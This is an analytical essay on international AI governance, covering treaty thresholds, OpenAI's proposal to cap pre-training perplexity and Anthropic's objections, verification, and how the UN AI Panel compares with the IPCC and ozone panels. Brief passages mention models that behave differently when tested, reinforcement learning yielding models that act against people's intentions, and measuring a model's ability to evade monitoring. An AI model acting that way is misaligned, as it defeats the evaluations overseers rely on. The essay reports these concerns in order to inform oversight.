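American nuclear regulation shows why scientists could not set the threshold alone. The regulator aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate the chance for a particular reactor, but deciding that 1 in 10,000 is low enough requires a judgement about how much risk the public should bear. The UN Panel could help estimate the risk from AI, but its non-prescriptive mandate stops it from recommending what level of risk governments should accept.

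A treaty could avoid part of this problem by setting the consequences in advance. For instance, governments could agree to pause a model if an assessment found that it enabled non-experts to make a dangerous pathogen. The assessors would then report only what they found, because the treaty would already specify the response.

The UN Panel would still be the wrong body to make most of these findings, since it cannot run tests or consider military AI. Its yearly report would also be too infrequent for updating computing thresholds, which some researchers want to revise as often as every couple of months. The treaty would need the safety institutes or an inspectorate to do the testing, but the Panel could review their methods and tell governments when a measure had stopped working.

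Treaty inspectors would also need a legal right to share evidence confidentially with one another, including evidence that companies withhold from the public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers. This was far better than no access, because METR saw the evidence and could publish its main conclusions. But a foreign government deciding whether to pause its own companies would have had to rely on METR's judgment of much of the evidence.

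Even with full access, the tests might not show whether a system is safe. Britain's safety institute says that current tests cannot certify this. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that their models are safe, as other high-risk industries must, but concede that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The treaty would have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues say that the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which favours caution. Today's evidence might never convince a strict institute, in which case the conditional treaty would work as a ban.

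### The companies look for a yardstick

In late 2026 the leading companies themselves began discussing limits and immediately ran into the problem of measurement. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that developers could share and published OpenAI's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain score.

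Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He also expects today's ways of checking a model's behaviour to get worse. He therefore wants developers to stop at a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning.

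Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair about enforcement but a little harsh overall, since Pachocki had offered a measure and a range.

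Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using this one as a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes these drawbacks.

Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model for good answers and actions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, even though it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

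A developer could also game the score. Kaplan argues that changes in training could make the score worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model built never to produce the letter Z would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero. Its loss on that token would be infinite, and so would its perplexity, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss a subtler one.

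Kaplan still worries that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Even honest companies could get misleading results. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens has an average loss of 1.0 per token, while one that divides it into 1,625 tokens has an average of 0.8 and appears closer to the limit. Comparing these averages would therefore restrict Anthropic first, which gives the company a commercial reason to object. The main argument does not depend on this comparison,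 however, because its examples are OpenAI's own models. Measuring loss per word or per character on a shared set of texts would largely correct for the difference in tokens.

Perplexity is also an odd way to measure how far AI exceeds human ability. Language models overtook people at predicting the next word years ago, so perplexity cannot measure how far ahead they are at science, persuasion or hacking.

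Despite these problems, perplexity still has some use as a measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from METR that it is much better than computing power alone, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Larsen and colleagues would support a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judged compliance and auditors could inspect the training data and methods. But they warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, so capabilities could jump if it ended or someone broke it.

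Kaplan would add measures of a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how companies divide their computing power, and says Anthropic will give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. More measures would be harder to game, but they would also give the companies more to argue about. If two companies that both say they want limits cannot yet agree on which measures to use, 193 governments will not reach agreement by postponing the details until after they have signed a treaty.

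The limits that companies have adopted so far are voluntary. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic could reverse either decision at any time. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include mandatory audits, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement.

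### Could anyone check?

Sceptics doubt that governments could verify compliance with a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues group verification methods into four types, ranked from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, satellite and energy monitoring, inspections, and devices built into chips. The most feasible methods show where the chips are, but finding out what the chips are doing takes the least feasible ones.

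Advocates can reply that inspectors do not need to watch every chip. Satellites and electricity use can reveal large data centres, cloud providers' reports can show who is using them, and inspectors can then visit the suspicious ones. This plan is reasonable for training runs that need 29,000 chips, but it would fail for a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which about 29 chips could reach in 100 days. Ho and colleagues also thought adequate monitoring between rival powers would be very difficult, although they hoped a shared interest in safety might make some of it possible.

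### Would the leading states sign?

The United States would not currently join a binding treaty, given its opposition to global rules on AI. Unless both leading powers joined, the treaty would have the same weakness as the Kyoto Protocol.

Advocates suggest several ways to start smaller. PauseAI would approach the United States and China first and then the EU. Others favour a framework convention, in which states accept general duties and negotiate specific limits in later protocols, as they did with climate change. The legal researchers José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas would list the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable, so that the specific limits are not postponed indefinitely.

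Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments might not act until AI has caused serious harm. In the meantime, they would require companies to report incidents and would have countries pass their own laws requiring security audits and customer checks. These steps are worth taking even if no treaty follows, and a government that already audits its developers would find it much easier to join one later.

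### Fixing the wrong number

A treaty could also lock in a threshold that soon stopped making sense. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Biden's threshold, which in 2023 seemed high enough to cover only the next generation of models, would not have covered most of them.

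The usual reply is that the treaty's members could revise the threshold, and Miotti and Wasil would have them meet at least once a year to do so. But members would have to keep lowering it. Estimates that Ho and colleagues cited in 2023 suggest that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard fell about tenfold every two years. If better algorithms explained the whole fall, the threshold would have to drop just as fast to keep covering equally capable models. Each reduction would extend the treaty to smaller data centres and make cheating harder to detect.

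The treaty might work better if it applied to any developer that controls more than a certain number of chips, whatever it trains on them. Inspectors can count chips, and a company could not avoid the treaty by finding a more efficient algorithm or shifting its effort to reinforcement learning. This rule would miss a small group that stole a powerful model or adapted one that anyone can download, but it would cover the handful of companies now building the most capable models, including the versions they have not released.

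## Does the climate panel's model suit AI?

Any international limit on AI would need findings that rival governments accept, and people who propose a body to produce them usually cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. The UN's weather and environment agencies set it up in 1988 to assess climate research for governments. The IPCC calls its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and governments chose the same description for the UN Panel. The two bodies differ most in how much say governments have. Governments decide what the IPCC studies and agree on every line of its summaries.

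### How the IPCC writes a report

In each cycle, three working groups report on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to limit climate change. A synthesis report then combines their findings. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* sets out the steps:

1. **Scoping.** Experts draft an outline, and governments agree on the scope, schedule and budget.
2. **Choosing authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists picks the authors, with an eye to expertise, region and gender.
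3. **First draft.** The authors assess the research, giving priority to peer-reviewed work. Outside experts can sign up to comment.
4. **Second draft.** The authors revise the report and draft a Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
5. **Final draft.** Governments send written comments on the summary.
6. **Approval.** Governments meet the authors and go through the summary line by line. They then accept the full report as a whole, without editing it.

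IPCC authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. For the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, the IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments across all rounds. The physical science group received 78,007 of them, or about 333 for each of its 234 authors, who were volunteers with other jobs. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

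Approval is the most unusual step. Authors attend to make sure that any change is scientifically sound and consistent with the full report (IPCC, 2024). Governments can therefore soften or delete a sentence, but they can't add a claim that the research doesn't support. When governments approved the summary of the latest synthesis report, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Such omissions matter because the summary is the part that ministers' speeches and news coverage use, as *The Politics of Approval* points out.

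In return, governments find it hard to disown the result. *Governmental Approval* quotes two former members of the IPCC's bureau, who credit the sessions with creating "broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge on climate change". They were praising their own institution, but the effect is plausible, since a negotiator whose government has agreed to a sentence can't easily dispute it at the next climate summit. The UN Panel's findings lack this protection because governments never approve them.

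### The dispute over the next reports

Control over the schedule also lets governments delay the work. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and governments have spent almost three years arguing about when its three main reports should come out. Keating (2026) explains in *Q&A* that the dispute is about the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028 and is meant to inform the next round of national climate targets.

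Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports finished in time for the stocktake. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that their reasons include scientific rigour, the burden of reviewing drafts and wider participation. These are reasonable concerns for a country with few climate scientists. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, notes that the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, which would leave them less than three years to finish. But oil exporters also have an obvious interest in a stocktake that lacks the latest science, and many of the poorest countries want the reports in time.

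At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments narrowed the choice to four timetables. The fastest would finish the third report in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. The governments failed to agree on one for the sixth time in a row, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. They also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC with a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

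Governments agreed on a budget for 2027 early on 4 December, but put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) adds that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" because work would continue only under very difficult conditions. Skea had warned in April that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026, so if he was right, the reports will be too late for the stocktake.

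An AI panel set up the same way would be vulnerable to the same tactic. A government that disliked a coming report on, say, open-weight models could refuse to agree on a publication date instead of challenging the science.

### Other ways to run an assessment

Another precedent is the biodiversity panel, IPBES, which governments founded in 2012. Like the IPCC, it has governments approve its summaries, but its assessments take about three years. It began by writing a conceptual framework so that researchers from different fields could use the same terms. Ho and colleagues suggest that an AI panel do the same, which seems sensible because AI standards bodies have no agreed definition of "safety".

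The ozone panels are older and more closely tied to a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its members must review those limits at least every four years using the latest evidence. Three panels supply that evidence. One covers the science, another the environmental effects, and the third technology and economics. Governments ask for the assessments but do not edit them line by line.

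The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments less control than the IPCC does. About 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated advisers for the interim version of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which 75 experts helped to produce in six months. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The nominees comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to change, so no government can block the text. Governments can still lose interest, however. A US Commerce Department official advised on the interim version, but in the second edition Bengio and colleagues list China, and not the United States, among the nominating countries.

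| Body | Who asks the questions | Who writes | Who approves | How often | Are benefits covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments | Experts chosen by a scientific bureau | Governments, line by line for the summary | Every 6–7 years | Covers ways to respond as well as harms |
| IPBES | Governments | Experts | Governments, line by line for the summary | About every 3 years | Yes, what nature provides to people |
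| Ozone panels | Members of the Montreal Protocol | Scientists and technical experts, some from industry | The panels, after peer review | At least every 4 years | Covers substitutes and their costs |
| UN Panel | Its members, within a UN mandate | Its 40 members, with UN staff | Its members | Yearly, plus briefs | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments set the subject; the writers choose the content | More than 30 independent experts | The chair and writers | About yearly, plus updates | Only briefly |

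### A young science

By 1988 scientists had known for over a century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and they had measured its rise in the air for 30 years. AI research has no equally settled theory that a government could use to predict how dangerous a model will be if its developer trains it with ten times more computing power. The interim report of 2024 said that research on general-purpose AI was "not yet settled science", and its contributors disagreed about whether progress was likely to slow down or become extremely rapid. Ho and colleagues add that research on advanced AI lacks the kind of strong scientific discipline that helped protect climate science from political interests.

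Climate science was also unsettled when the IPCC started, which weakens this objection. In its first report, in 1990, the panel could not determine whether people had caused the warming seen so far. It found a "discernible human influence" in 1995 and first called that influence unequivocal in 2021. Governments agreed on the UN climate convention in 1992, before either finding. Bommasani similarly points out that climate scientists disagreed vehemently at first and reached consensus only through sustained effort.

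An AI panel could also adopt the IPCC's way of handling uncertainty. The IPCC uses fixed terms for probability, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. It separately grades its confidence in a finding by the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The UN Panel gave no such grades in July, and adding them would need no new powers and little money.

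### Private data

Anyone can measure the temperature or sample the air without a company's permission. In 2018 scientists reported from atmospheric measurements that emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying chemical, were rising again, and others later used such measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

Companies keep much of the evidence about frontier AI private, so an IPCC for AI would be summarising a literature with large gaps, however carefully its reviewers worked. Some AI models also behave differently when they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when scientists measure a glacier.

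The ozone panels had a similar problem, because chemical companies knew the most about which substitutes would work and what they would cost. The technology panel therefore included experts from industry alongside those from governments and universities. This gave it practical knowledge it could not have found in journals, at the risk of letting companies understate what was possible. The method suits questions such as how much a safeguard costs. It is less suitable for deciding whether a company's own model is dangerous, since the company employing the expert could lose billions of dollars if the model is judged dangerous.

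### How fast does a report age?

AI differs from climate most in how fast it changes. METR's older estimate was that the time horizons of AI models double every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth in a year (2<sup>12/7</sup>). In November 2026 it reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year (2<sup>12/3.6</sup>).

| Time since the evidence was current | Roughly the gap for | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
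|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | The UN Panel's September brief | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1 year | A yearly report | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 3 years | An IPBES assessment | 35-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 6 years | An IPCC cycle | 1,250-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

These numbers illustrate how quickly a report ages and are not a forecast. Under the last number, a model that can do an hour's work today could in six years do a task that would take one person more than 500 years. Growth can also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, though METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

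The table is a little unfair to the IPCC, because its reports are fairly current when published. For the sixth assessment, authors could include papers that journals had accepted up to one to three months before the final draft was completed. But the reports go out of date while governments wait years for the next one. A yearly AI report has a milder version of this problem. If its figures are two months old on publication, they will be 14 months old just before the next edition. By then the time horizon would have grown fourfold at the older rate and about 15-fold at the newer one.

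The measure also covers a narrow range of work, since METR's tasks are largely in software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to mark. The tests also become too easy as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones to measure better models.

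Other findings last longer. A study of how pupils learn with a chatbot may remain useful after the chatbot is obsolete, and a finding about who can appeal against an automated benefits decision stays true until the law changes. Rushing these to keep up with coding benchmarks would be a mistake.

Bengio and his team adapted to the faster findings by publishing a short update on capabilities and risks in October 2025, nine months after the first edition. The update's foreword, in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), describes the field as "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Short updates leave less time for review, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the UN Panel's briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports. Short updates are probably still better for claims about what the newest models can do, because a thoroughly checked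 description of last year's models can mislead a government more than a slightly rough one of this year's.

### What have assessments achieved?

The IPCC's reports have come out shortly before several important climate agreements. The first preceded the 1992 climate convention, the second preceded the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and Keating reports that the fifth has been credited with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. Governments used the reports, but it is hard to tell whether they would have agreed to less without them. The IPCC seems to have helped governments agree on a goal, but global greenhouse gas emissions are roughly 50% higher than in 1990.

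The ozone panels have a better record. In 1987 developed countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. After the panels' first assessments showed that this cut would not protect the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

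The panels can't take all the credit for this. A small number of companies made most CFCs, substitutes became available quickly, and the hole over Antarctica was alarming. The treaty also let members act on the scientists' findings by tightening the limits on chemicals it already covered, without ratifying a new agreement each time. AI has no such treaty, so even an excellent panel can only inform governments and hope that they act.

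IPBES is harder to judge. In 2019 it estimated that around a million species were at risk of extinction, and three years later governments agreed on new global biodiversity targets. Those targets run to 2030, so there is no final result to assess.

The contrast between climate and ozone suggests that government approval of scientific findings matters less than having a practical way to use them. Governments never negotiated the ozone assessments line by line, yet they acted on them faster than on the climate summaries they had approved. Two cases can't prove this, especially since giving up CFCs was far cheaper than giving up fossil fuels, but they are a reason to doubt that line-by-line approval is what AI governance most needs.

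### Does consensus understate risk?

People who have to agree on a text tend to drop what they can't agree on, and the worst outcomes are often the most disputed. Bommasani supports a consensus process but acknowledges this criticism, citing Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues on the IPCC. To reach agreement, IPCC authors often focus on expected outcomes they can quantify, which can play down or leave out extreme ones.

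Sea level is the standard example. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because scientists could not yet model it well. The report disclosed the omission, but the numbers were much easier to remember than the caveat. In 2013, with better ice models, the IPCC raised the top of its range to 98 centimetres.

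The bias does not affect all of the IPCC's work. Its temperature projections have held up well, and its 2007 assessment overstated a danger by wrongly claiming that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. That error helped prompt an outside review of the IPCC's procedures in 2010. The claim appeared in a chapter, not in the summary that governments had approved.

An AI panel may be more vulnerable to this bias than the IPCC. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that experts contest both the scenarios in which AI would cause a catastrophe and the numbers that go into them. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

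Suppose nine members of a ten-member panel put the chance of some disaster at 1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 30 per cent. A text that reflects the majority would give about 1 per cent. A government that trusted all ten equally would use the average, 3.9 per cent, and might be willing to spend nearly four times as much on prevention. The tenth member may be wrong, but readers who never see that estimate can't take it into account.

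The best remedy is to publish the range of opinion. The interim AI safety report included a section on differing views, and the second edition used forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to show several possible outcomes. The UN Panel could do the same. Its July report did not show how far its members disagreed.

### Could a conference do it?

Bommasani would have the AI research community build a consensus itself, through NeurIPS. More than 16,000 people attended this conference in 2024, which gives it a far wider reach among AI researchers than any panel of 40. He suggests three low-cost trials:

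- a standing working group that discusses AI policy all year and presents its conclusions at the conference
- a special track for papers that survey scientists' views, or analyse why studies conflict
- a public debate on a disputed question, with a survey of researchers before and after it

He would start with two technical questions that lawmakers have already faced. The EU's AI Act requires tests that reflect "the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed on which tests those are. They also disagree about whether computing power is a good way to decide which models to regulate. Consensus on these questions would be useful even if researchers never agreed on how much to regulate AI.

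Bommasani expects two objections. Some researchers will say that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope. He replies that the conference has often widened its scope and already accepts papers on AI policy. Others will say that the field is too divided, since some experts predict that AI will replace all human labour within a few years and others consider it a normal technology. He replies that people who disagree about the future can still agree on better measurements, or on what evidence would change their minds.

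The second reply is convincing, but the plan has other problems. Companies fund much of the conference and send many of its attendees. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules, like those NeurIPS uses for reviewing papers, can manage this. Those rules keep reviewers from judging their colleagues' papers, a much smaller matter than an industry voting on how governments should regulate it. Machine learning researchers also have no special expertise in employment, child development or human rights. And a government that had no part in the process would have little reason to accept the outcome.

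The surveys are the most promising part. They would cost little and show how opinion is distributed among thousands of researchers, by employer and country. NeurIPS could run them every year and give the results to the UN Panel, which lacks a formal way to consult outsiders. That would be more useful than a competing consensus, and Bommasani himself warns that parallel efforts can fragment agreement.

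### How to find out which design works

No one has compared these designs directly, but the UN Panel could do so at modest cost. It could take a set of findings of similar difficulty, submit a randomly chosen half to governments for line-by-line approval, and publish the other half on its own authority. Independent readers who did not know which findings governments had approved could then judge how closely the wording of each matched the evidence. A year later, researchers could count how many governments had used each finding in a law, a budget or a negotiating position.

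The IPCC's model would be worth reconsidering if governments used the approved findings much more and approval took only a few weeks. If approval took six months, a finding about AI agents would be badly out of date before anyone read it, and shared ownership would not make up for that. Approval may help on subjects that change slowly, such as discrimination, but hinder work on those that change quickly, such as hacking.

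Testing for understated risk would take longer. Before drafting began, each member could privately record a probability for specific events, such as an AI agent disabling a hospital's computers within two years. Researchers could compare those estimates with the published text, and later with what happened. If the text consistently understated the risk compared with both the estimates and the outcomes, that would show that the drafting process had weakened the warning. This test would work for events that happen fairly often, but not for an unprecedented catastrophe. For that, the spread of the members' estimates may be the best evidence a government can get.

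## Can a panel be independent and still be heeded?

Governments cannot weaken the UN Panel's findings, because they do not approve its text, but they may also see little reason to use them. The standard account of this problem comes from David Cash and his co-authors, who studied why officials act on some scientific advice and ignore the rest. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, give the long version, and the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) gives the short one. They argue that advice needs three qualities:

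- Credibility: people believe that the information meets scientific standards.
- Relevance, which they call salience: the information bears on a decision somebody has to make, and arrives in time.
- Legitimacy: people think the process was fair and took their interests into account.

A report that is strong on two of these qualities can still be ignored if it is weak on the third. Suppose officials use a report only if it scores at least 5 out of 10 on each of credibility, legitimacy and relevance. They would ignore a report that scores 9, 9 and 3, which averages 7, but use one that scores 6 on all three. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which members of the biodiversity treaty largely ignored because it addressed questions they cared little about. The IPCC's problem in its early years was legitimacy, as participants from developing countries began to question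 why so few of their scientists were involved.

Making a panel more useful can make it look less credible, and vice versa. If ministers help choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Shutting ministers out makes the scientists look more credible, but they may then study questions that governments don't need answered. Some steps help in every respect, such as adding scientists from poorer countries to a panel that rich countries dominate.

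The most detailed success in the study comes from south-western Nebraska, where farmers depend on an aquifer. Farmers and state managers asked scientists questions such as what a cap on pumping would achieve. Federal and university scientists built a model and kept control of its quality through peer review. A local water manager and a farm adviser carried questions and results between the two groups and answered to both. In the late 1990s, managers in parts of Texas who lacked such links wanted to limit pumping but had no model that would convince local people.

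The theory explains failures a little too easily. Researchers who already know that officials ignored a report can usually find some quality it lacked. Cash and colleagues also admit they have found no formula for balancing the three qualities. Their account works better as a checklist than as a prediction, and *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* is one paper that uses it that way.

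On this checklist, the UN Panel's design is strongest on credibility. The wide range of nationalities among its members helps with legitimacy. Relevance got the least attention, since governments can formally tell the Panel what they need only by speaking to its co-chairs in the General Assembly.

### Six months of drafts

Governments considered giving themselves much more say over the panel. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain chaired the negotiations in 2025, and successive texts strengthened and then weakened the link between governments and scientists. The first text, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), lists ideas from early consultations. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes the first full draft.

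| Text, 2025 | Who chooses the members | How governments reach the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | The Global Dialogue can suggest topics |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | The advisers contribute to reports that the experts lead |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20: governments elect ten and the Secretary-General appoints ten | A "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year, discusses the Panel's work and gives it input |
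| Second revision, 4 June | The Assembly appoints 40 people from the Secretary-General's list | One exchange a year in the Assembly |
| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two members per nationality | Up to two exchanges a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, but the limit applies to affiliation instead, and the reference to governments' nominations disappears | Up to two exchanges a year |
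| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | The same, with both limits, and governments' nominations return | Up to two exchanges a year |

The May text gave governments the most influence. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains that the Plenary would have been a subsidiary body of the General Assembly. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that these countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance. They also wanted more involvement in nominating experts. The Global North, he writes, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". The drafts do not name the delegations behind each change, so this account comes from one participant on one side, but it fits the texts.

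Twenty days later, a new draft removed the Plenary. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that this draft also specified for the first time that the Panel's report must be non-prescriptive. Governments may have given up influence over the report's text in exchange for limits on what it could recommend to them.

Developing countries and campaigners both disliked the draft, for nearly opposite reasons. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reports that the Group of 77 and China could not support it and wanted states to have the primary role. Global Partners Digital itself called the draft "a clear regression", partly because it found the new way of appointing members too state-centric.

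Protection against company influence caused much less trouble and grew stronger in later drafts. The early June draft of the UN General Assembly resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows that disclosure became a requirement later that month.

On 17 July the two chairs circulated what they called the final draft. In their covering letter, Chan Valverde (2025) and the other chair gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. At least one government probably did, because the resolution that the Assembly adopted in August differs from that draft.

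The richer states were right to fear a body that would elect half of the people choosing the scientists and then comment on the scientists' work. But by Oweke's account, the developing countries wanted far less than the line-by-line approval that governments have at the IPCC. For example, a forum could have asked for a brief on translation tools without changing the answer. The Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise in which a council of governments could review the Panel's work and add footnotes. A government could then have recorded its objection without deleting the sentence it disliked.

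### The missing rulebook

Governments also failed to agree on how the Panel should work. Oweke says they adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The resolution does not specify how members settle a disagreement, who judges a conflict of interest or how the Panel chooses its subjects. Members must take part in "drafting and reviewing", but nothing requires outside review of drafts. All member governments decide such rules together at the IPCC and the biodiversity panel, whereas the UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work them out themselves.

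When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, a British delegate urged them to "agree between themselves" how to write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the speech, and Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* gives the speaker's country.

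In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden write that the July report did not set out such procedures. They found no explanation of how the Panel decided what to write when its members disagreed, and it was unclear to them whether governments could filter the Panel's findings or whether the Panel set its own agenda.

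The documents answer most of that second complaint. The resolution lets the Panel choose the subjects of its briefs, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states in the report that it had "full discretion" over the content. The complaint about disagreement is much harder to answer, because a minister cannot learn from "broad consensus" among 40 people which findings they argued over.

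### Four company scientists

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. He adds that some of these companies are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The four probably know things about building AI that no professor does, which is a good reason to include them. But if each member joined only one of the seven working groups, a group would have five or six people, and a single company scientist could greatly influence a chapter.

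Removing those four would not end the industry's influence on the panel. The count leaves out anyone who works for a company elsewhere, owns shares or advises a start-up, and Oweke notes that industry funds much of AI research.

Company influence is also hard to detect by reading the report, because critics can blame the industry for almost any emphasis. A company might want the Panel to play down dangers so that governments regulate less. But Salvaggio argues that warnings about AI's terrifying power work as free advertising for the companies that sell it (*How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, 2026). If both reassuring and alarming findings can count as signs of company influence, readers need to know who had a conflict of interest in each chapter and whether that person stepped aside.

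Candidates had to declare their interests to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues found no members' declarations in the report. They compare three ways of handling such declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend full publication, which seems right for a panel whose subject is a handful of very rich companies.

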